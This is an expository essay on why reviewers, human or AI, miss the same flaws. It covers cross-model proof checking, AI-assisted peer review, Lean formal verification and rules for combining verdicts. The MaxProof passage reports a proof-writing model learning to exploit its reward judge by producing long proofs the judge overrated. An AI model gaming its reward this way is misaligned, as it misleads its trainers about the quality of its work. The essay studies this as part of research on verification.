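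In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in olympiad-level solutions by three models, which then checked each other's work and their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Those errors may have been harder to see, so Gemini's difficulty may not reflect a blind spot for its own mistakes. In the same study, a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a small OpenAI model was hardly better than one check, whereas letting the model reason for longer helped a lot.

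We need two models to check the same proofs to tell whether a model has a blind spot for its own errors or the proofs are just hard to check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way. On o3's proofs, Gemini was right 89% of the time and o3 was right 81% of the time. On Gemini's proofs, o3 was right 92% of the time and Gemini 91%. So o3 seems to have had particular trouble with its own proofs, while Gemini had little or none.

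One reason a second look adds so little may be that the model already checks its work as it writes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models that are better at solving problems are also more likely to accept wrong solutions of their own or from their own family. Qwen3 models wrote remarks such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions. The remaining mistakes are ones these checks missed, and a fresh session mostly repeats the same checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models.

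Models also share a tendency to be lenient. In *Hard2Verify*, the weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. In *AdvancedMathBench*, models had more trouble rejecting invalid proofs than accepting valid ones. Reviewers this lenient would often approve the same flawed proof even if their errors were independent.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had 20 models grade them (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, October 2026). None of the models agreed with the experts' grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

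### Human reviewers with the same assistant

Human reviewers who never speak to each other can still gain a new shared source of error if they all consult similar models. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) looked for signs of this in reviews from ICLR and other conferences and journals. GPT-6 Luna listed the problems each review raised, then matched those shared by different reviews of the same paper. Gusev calculated the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

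The average overlap in ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews didn't get shorter, but a third reviewer added an average of 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. Over the same period, the share of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited rose from 45% to 63%.

Papers differ in how obvious their faults are, so Gusev compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. Two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones in 2026–2027. Several checks make it less likely that this gap comes from the method:

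- **Wording:** two reviews in the same AI style might be easier to match. When Luna polished or rewrote old human reviews while keeping their points, overlap rose by less than one point.
- **Type of reviewer:** the detector might pick out people who would raise common criticisms anyway. Gusev applied it to reviews from before ChatGPT, flagging the 45% with the highest scores, and the gap was negative or close to zero.
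- **Choice of tools:** a second detector gave a gap of 5.4 points, and three other models that extracted and matched the problems themselves also found more overlap between flagged reviews.
- **Length of the lists:** the gap remained when Gusev compared only pairs of reviews with the same numbers of problems.

These findings don't establish that AI use caused the overlap. Reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may differ from the rest, for example by having less time or knowing less about the topic. The labels are also imprecise, since the detector flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and a reviewer can take ideas from a model without leaving a trace in the text.

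The year-to-year rise is even harder to interpret. Overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If all pairs had risen by that amount, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical" weaknesses, which might lead reviewers to focus on the same main problems. But the form can't explain the gap within a paper, because all its reviewers filled in the same one.

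Overlap can also be good, as when two reviewers both find a fatal flaw. Gusev measured which problems the reviewers raised, so we don't know whether they also missed more of the same flaws. The drop in how much a third reviewer adds is a better reason for concern, because editors ask for a third review mainly to find what the first two missed.

A randomised trial could settle whether AI use is the cause, and ICML ran one for its 2026 conference. It assigned reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited use. The two groups differed less in AI use than the policies intended, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Comparing overlap under the two policies would still give much better evidence than comparing flagged and unflagged reviews, but the public records don't show which policy applied to which review.

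## Reviewers that differ in kind

Two reviewers are most likely to miss the same flaw when the same thing misleads both. So a new reviewer helps most by differing from the others in whatever caused their mistakes. Reviewers can differ in at least four ways, which the table applies to Kempe's proof.

| What differs | Example for Kempe's proof | Shared cause it can remove | What can still go wrong for everyone |
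|---|---|---|---|
| The reader, or the AI model | A mathematician with different training reads it | Common training and habits | Some flaws are hard for all readers to see |
| The assigned task | One reader only tries to break the step with two colour exchanges | Everyone looking for the same kind of fault | The readers lack the same knowledge |
| The evidence | One reader tries the method on maps instead of reading the text | Persuasive wording | The maps are too small to show the failure |
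| The method | A program checks a formal version | A reader's sense of what is plausible | The formal version states the wrong claim |

### Critical triangulation

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, separates two meanings of expert independence, autonomy in Dellsén's sense and difference of perspective. Ten identical experts who each decide alone contribute little more than one would, because in effect they check the same evidence ten times.

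Wright argues that both kinds of independence are valuable because of a mechanism called critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that examines a claim from a wider range of relevant viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. Suppose the claim is about how a policy will affect long-term unemployment. A macroeconomist from the US Federal Reserve, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist should notice more weaknesses than three Federal Reserve macroeconomists. But if the sociologist defers to the macroeconomist, the group loses the objections that only a sociologist would have raised. Variety and autonomy therefore each achieve little without the other.

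This argument also fills a gap in Dellsén's proof, which assumes that autonomous experts and copiers are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Copiers agree more often overall, so under that assumption all their extra agreement is on false claims. Wright points out that we could just as well assume both groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim. The extra agreement would then all be on true claims, and the copiers would be more reliable.

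Probability theory alone can't show which assumption is better. Critical triangulation gives a reason to expect that some of the extra agreement is on false claims, since a group that uses fewer viewpoints has fewer chances to notice an error. Wright presents this as a claim about how groups reason and accepts that other effects might outweigh it, so it needs testing.

### A second opinion from another model

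*When Does a Second Model Help?*, by Song, tests whether a different language model notices different errors. Song used 30 files in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the files and planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing feature. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the files in 900 sessions, 90 under each of ten conditions.

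Song scored the reviews by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, the reviewer has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%. Reporting everything that looks suspicious raises recall but lowers precision, so it doesn't guarantee a high F1.

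Claude's average F1 was 27.1% when it reviewed a file in the same session where it had written the file, and 28.6% in a fresh session that contained only the file. That difference could easily be chance. Asking Claude to review the file again in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%, the only result that differed significantly from the fresh session's. The table gives the scores for reviews outside the original session.

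| Reviewer | Saw only the file | Also saw the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

Using a different model as the reviewer was not enough to get a good review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session.

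Combining reviews from different models made more of a difference. In the first round, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors in fresh sessions and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had only 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the 14.0-point gain from using both models runs from 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

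The two models' misses were still far from independent. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65, a correlation of 0.31. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found to only 58.0%.

### Difference or ability

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differs from Claude or because it was the better reviewer. One way to tell is to compare two GPT-5.4 reviews with one review from each model. On the 29 files where Song could make this comparison, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The gain from mixing models was about 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so there may have been no gain.

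Claude's results also varied a lot, with its three rounds of fresh reviews finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. A second Claude review therefore had much less to contribute than GPT-5.4's review, which found 64, regardless of whether the two models miss different errors.

To separate the explanations, each model would have to write some of the files and review all of them. If difference is what matters, then after GPT-5.4 reviews its own files, a Claude review should add more than a second GPT-5.4 review. If ability is what matters, the stronger reviewer should add more regardless of which model wrote the file. Song recommends a similar experiment.

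The type of file seems to matter too. On tutorials, the outside models scored higher than Claude under every condition. On programs, Claude's fresh sessions scored highest, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether this reversal could be due to chance.

Outside models also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. By a rough keyword count, these made up about 9% of their reports that matched no planted error. Most of these were false claims that a feature or tool didn't exist.

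Song discloses several problems with the data:

- **Doubtful records:** in one run of self-reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they may not have been Claude's. Song excluded the run. Including it would widen the gap between self-review and a fresh session from 1.5 points to 4.1. The raw output of Claude's other reviews no longer exists either.
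- **Failed sessions:** fourteen sessions with outside models crashed or gave unreadable output. Song first counted them as reviews that found nothing, then excluded them.
- **Automatic matching:** a report could earn credit just for naming the right line, and a real fault that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. The program matched keywords against Korean descriptions, although 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English, so it may have underrated Claude.
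- **Access to files:** GPT-5.4 could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its reports mention the answer key.
- **Choice of runs:** the 56.7% comes from the most successful pairing. Other pairings of Claude with GPT-5.4 found as little as 44.7%.

Song also repeated the comparison on older data from another test, where pairing different models raised the share of errors caught by only 0.5 points, well within chance. The study is therefore some evidence that adding a strong outside reviewer helps, but weak evidence that it helps because the reviewer is different.

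*Beyond Self-Checking*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, measures the overlap between models more directly. It describes Sup, a system in which nine models check each other's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The correlation was 0.77 within a model family and 0.54 between families. Sup uses these figures to choose a checker unlike the model that wrote the answer. The gap is much wider than in Kohli's panel of nine judges, whose errors were nearly as correlated between companies as within them.

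Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws. If they were independent, they would both miss 9% of flaws. They both miss 25% if their misses have a correlation of 0.77, and 20% if the correlation is 0.54. On these figures, a reviewer from another family is worth having because it lowers the shared misses from 25% to 20%, but that removes only about a third of the excess over the independent rate.

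Sup answered 52.15% of 1,369 questions correctly, 7.41 percentage points more than the best single model. Choosing among the models' answers by confidence would have gained about 4.5 of those points. Sup also combined parts of wrong answers into new ones, but this solved only three questions that every model had got wrong.

### Giving each reviewer a different task

An editor with only one model available can still ask each session to look for something different. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, built a pool of 20 such reviewers from two small models. The reviewers differed in what they checked, such as the mathematics or the logic, and in how they checked it, such as going through a solution step by step or giving an immediate verdict. For each question, a model wrote 16 answers, every reviewer approved or rejected each one, and the system chose the answer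 with the most approvals.

The fairest test of variety compares these mixed panels with the best single reviewer, run the same number of times. On 300 general-knowledge questions, the mixed panels were better by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on which of four models wrote the answers. On 100 graduate-level science questions, they ranged from 6 points worse to 8 points better. Varied tasks may help a little, but these samples are too small to be sure.

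One of their examples shows a risk of dividing up the work. Five reviewers checked a wrong solution to a maths problem. One looked only for mistakes in converting units, and approved the solution because the problem had no units to convert. Another, which gave an immediate verdict, also approved it, but the other three found the mistake.

The unit checker's approval should have counted as an abstention. Counting it as a vote does little harm when a system is choosing between 16 answers, because the checker will probably approve all of them and leave their ranking unchanged. But on a panel that has to accept or reject one proof, it would add a vote for acceptance from a reviewer that had checked nothing relevant.

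Song compared changing the reviewer's task with changing the model in a small security audit. Three models each examined two software libraries from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. The overlap between two reviews, measured as the number of problems both reported divided by the number either reported, averaged 23% when the same model took two perspectives and 15% when two models took the same one. Changing the model therefore made the reports more distinct than changing the perspective did, but nobody checked whether the problems were real, so the lower overlap may reflect different false alarms.

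Removing Claude's earlier conversation had no clear effect on which planted errors it found. Reviews done without that conversation shared 60% of their findings with its self-reviews, about the same overlap as between repeated reviews under the same conditions. A reviewer can get new evidence by running a program or trying a difficult map, but seeing less of the same material doesn't provide any.

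### Checking by another method

All these reviewers, apart from any that run tests, judge an argument by reading it. A proof checker such as Lean instead uses a core program, the kernel, to test whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Naik and colleagues found that language models sometimes supply a missing justification themselves. The kernel can't do this, and a familiar or confident style doesn't affect its result. So it is very unlikely to accept a faulty step for the same reason as a language model or a person.

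This made it possible to check a proof that nobody could have read in time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read without a break at one second per line. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

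Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to verify a proof before announcing the result. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on equations of fluid flow in September with Lean-verified proofs, but held back another because its verification had not finished.

People can also combine a formal check with an ordinary one. Claude is the named author of an August 2026 paper on the zeta function (Claude, 2026). Ralph Furman and Alpöge worked through the argument independently, while Eric Easley directed a formal version in Lean. Unlike a successful Lean check alone, a human derivation can show that people understand what the theorem means and why it is true.

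### What a formal check leaves open

Lean verifies the proof of the statement in the file, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author says it means.

In *MENTA v6*, González (May 2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and said that the file contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a line labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. A theorem about a placeholder may be valid without proving anything about the real zeta function.

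For the Riemann hypothesis itself, mathematicians had a statement to compare with in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added it more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so they could not have shaped it to suit that proof, and other mathematicians had time to examine it.

A statement's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The greatest element of a set must belong to the set and be at least as large as every other member. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, notes that a proof file could redefine `IsGreatest`, Lean's term for this, to require only membership. Lean would then accept a proof that 5 is the greatest element of {1, 5, 9}.

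Lwin's system guards against this by combining different kinds of checks. A program compares the statement with the original and looks for redefined terms and extra assumptions. A language model in a fresh session then compiles the proof again and looks for similar tricks, without seeing the work of the model that wrote it. On 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, this reviewer approved 662 proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second. For some larger tasks, the system also runs a separately written kernel to protect against a bug in Lean's own kernel, but both kernels check the same statement.

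Keeping the original statement intact doesn't help if it was wrong. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that confirms a user's statements are unchanged before it returns a proof. On two sets of tasks about the correctness of programs, the service disproved one of 189 statements in the first set and nine of 600 in the second. The disproved statement in the first set had left out a condition that the theorem needed.

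A true statement that is weaker than intended is harder to notice than a false one. A sound system should never find a proof of the false statement, but Lean will accept a proof of the weaker one, and nobody then has an obvious reason to look again.

### SafeJIT

A theorem can also rest on a wrong description of the world. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a Lean proof that no program can crash it. The engine turns frequently used parts of a program into machine code while it runs, a technique that has caused many security faults in web browsers. AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5, guided by one researcher, wrote 6,500 lines of code for the engine and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks.

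To state the theorem, the agents also had to write a formal model of how a program runs under Linux. In that model, a crash is a state from which the program can't continue, so the proof has to show that the engine never reaches one. Two of the model's assumptions were too optimistic, and each hid a bug in the engine:

- **Stale instructions:** a processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache. After the engine writes new machine code, some processors may run the old copies unless the engine asks Linux to clear them. That request can fail, and the engine ignored the result. The model had no instruction cache, so the proof went through anyway.
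- **High addresses:** the engine stores memory addresses in 48 bits. The model assumed that Linux only uses addresses below 2³⁸, but some systems can use addresses up to 2⁵⁶. The engine would have cut the longest ones short and used the wrong memory.

Testing had missed both bugs, even though it included about 200 hostile programs and comparisons with another JavaScript engine. Ebner then asked an agent built on a different model how strong the safety claim was and which assumptions were unrealistic. The agent pointed out both problems within minutes. After the original agents corrected the model of Linux, the old proofs failed at the places where the engine needed fixing.

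The engine and the description of Linux had the same blind spot because sessions of the same AI model wrote both. Lean couldn't correct this, since it takes the description as given. Ebner concludes that the description needs as much review as the code, and proposes making an attack by a different agent a routine step.

As in Song's study, we can't tell how much the change of model mattered. The task also changed, from completing a proof to looking for unrealistic assumptions. A fresh session of Claude given the new agent's instructions might have found both problems too.

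Formal checking still made the human reviewer's job far smaller. According to Ebner, a person has to check the theorem's statement, the description of the machine and operating system, and the axioms the proof uses, but can leave the rest of the proof to Lean.

### Combining unlike reviewers

Majority rule loses much of the benefit of using different kinds of reviewers. If only one reviewer can see a certain type of flaw, the others will usually outvote that reviewer. When reviewers give scores, taking the lowest score avoids this, and it applies the same principle as rejecting an argument if any reviewer objects.

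*MaxProof* describes how the AI company MiniMax used this rule to train its M3 model to write proofs. Other language models scored each proof, and the scores served as rewards. In an earlier attempt with a simpler judge, the model learned to exploit the judge. During training, the share of proofs that the judge rated highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, and the proofs grew to almost three times their original length.

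To train M3, MiniMax used three verifiers built from two models. Some had a marking scheme and others looked for errors without one. A proof's reward was the lowest of their scores. MiniMax knew that this would reject more sound proofs but considered false acceptances much worse. That makes sense in training, where losing one good proof does little harm, while rewarding a bad one makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

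MiniMax still used majority voting to choose between finished proofs. The system compared them in pairs, took three votes on each pair, and kept the winner. A strict rule would not have helped, because the system had to keep one proof from each pair.

To see the drawback of strictness, suppose there are three reviewers, one specialising in calculations, one in logic and one in missing cases. Each flawed argument has one flaw, which is equally likely to be any of these three kinds. Each reviewer catches 90% of flaws in their own speciality and 20% of other flaws, and wrongly rejects 10% of sound arguments. Their errors are otherwise independent.

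The lowest-score rule accepts a flawed argument only if the specialist and both of the others miss the flaw:

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%

Majority rule accepts it if both of the others miss it, or if the specialist and exactly one of the others do:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 67.2%

Majority rule therefore misses more flaws than a single reviewer chosen at random, who would miss 56.7% of them. But the lowest-score rule still rejects 27.1% of sound arguments, while majority rule rejects only 2.8%, as in the first example of three reviewers. The table applies these rates to 1,000 arguments.

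| Arguments under review | Result | Majority | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flawed, 500 sound | Flawed arguments accepted | 336 | 32 |
| 500 flawed, 500 sound | Sound arguments rejected | 14 | 136 |
| 100 flawed, 900 sound | Flawed arguments accepted | 67 | 6 |
| 100 flawed, 900 sound | Sound arguments rejected | 25 | 244 |

When half the arguments are flawed, the strict rule wrongly rejects about 0.4 more sound arguments for each false acceptance it prevents. When only a tenth are flawed, that figure rises to 3.6. A journal with mostly sound submissions might consider that too many, unless a single false acceptance could do great harm. The rule also rejects more sound arguments with each added specialist, and with nine it would reject 61% of them.

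An editor can reject fewer sound arguments by having someone test each objection first. Suppose that, among the arguments the panel rejected, this check clears 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. With 500 sound and 500 flawed arguments, the strict rule then rejects 27 sound arguments instead of 136 and accepts 55 flawed ones instead of 32.

Lean shouldn't have an ordinary vote on such a panel. Two readers who find a step convincing have no good reason to overrule Lean when it shows that the step doesn't follow, although a failed check may only mean that the formal version is incomplete. Lean's approval also doesn't rebut a reader's objection that the theorem states the wrong thing. A formal proof should need approval from both Lean and someone who has examined its statement and assumptions, because neither check can replace the other. Among reviewers who all read the same text,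 requiring unanimity at least reveals disagreements, as when GPT-5.4 rejected three attempted proofs that Gemini had approved.
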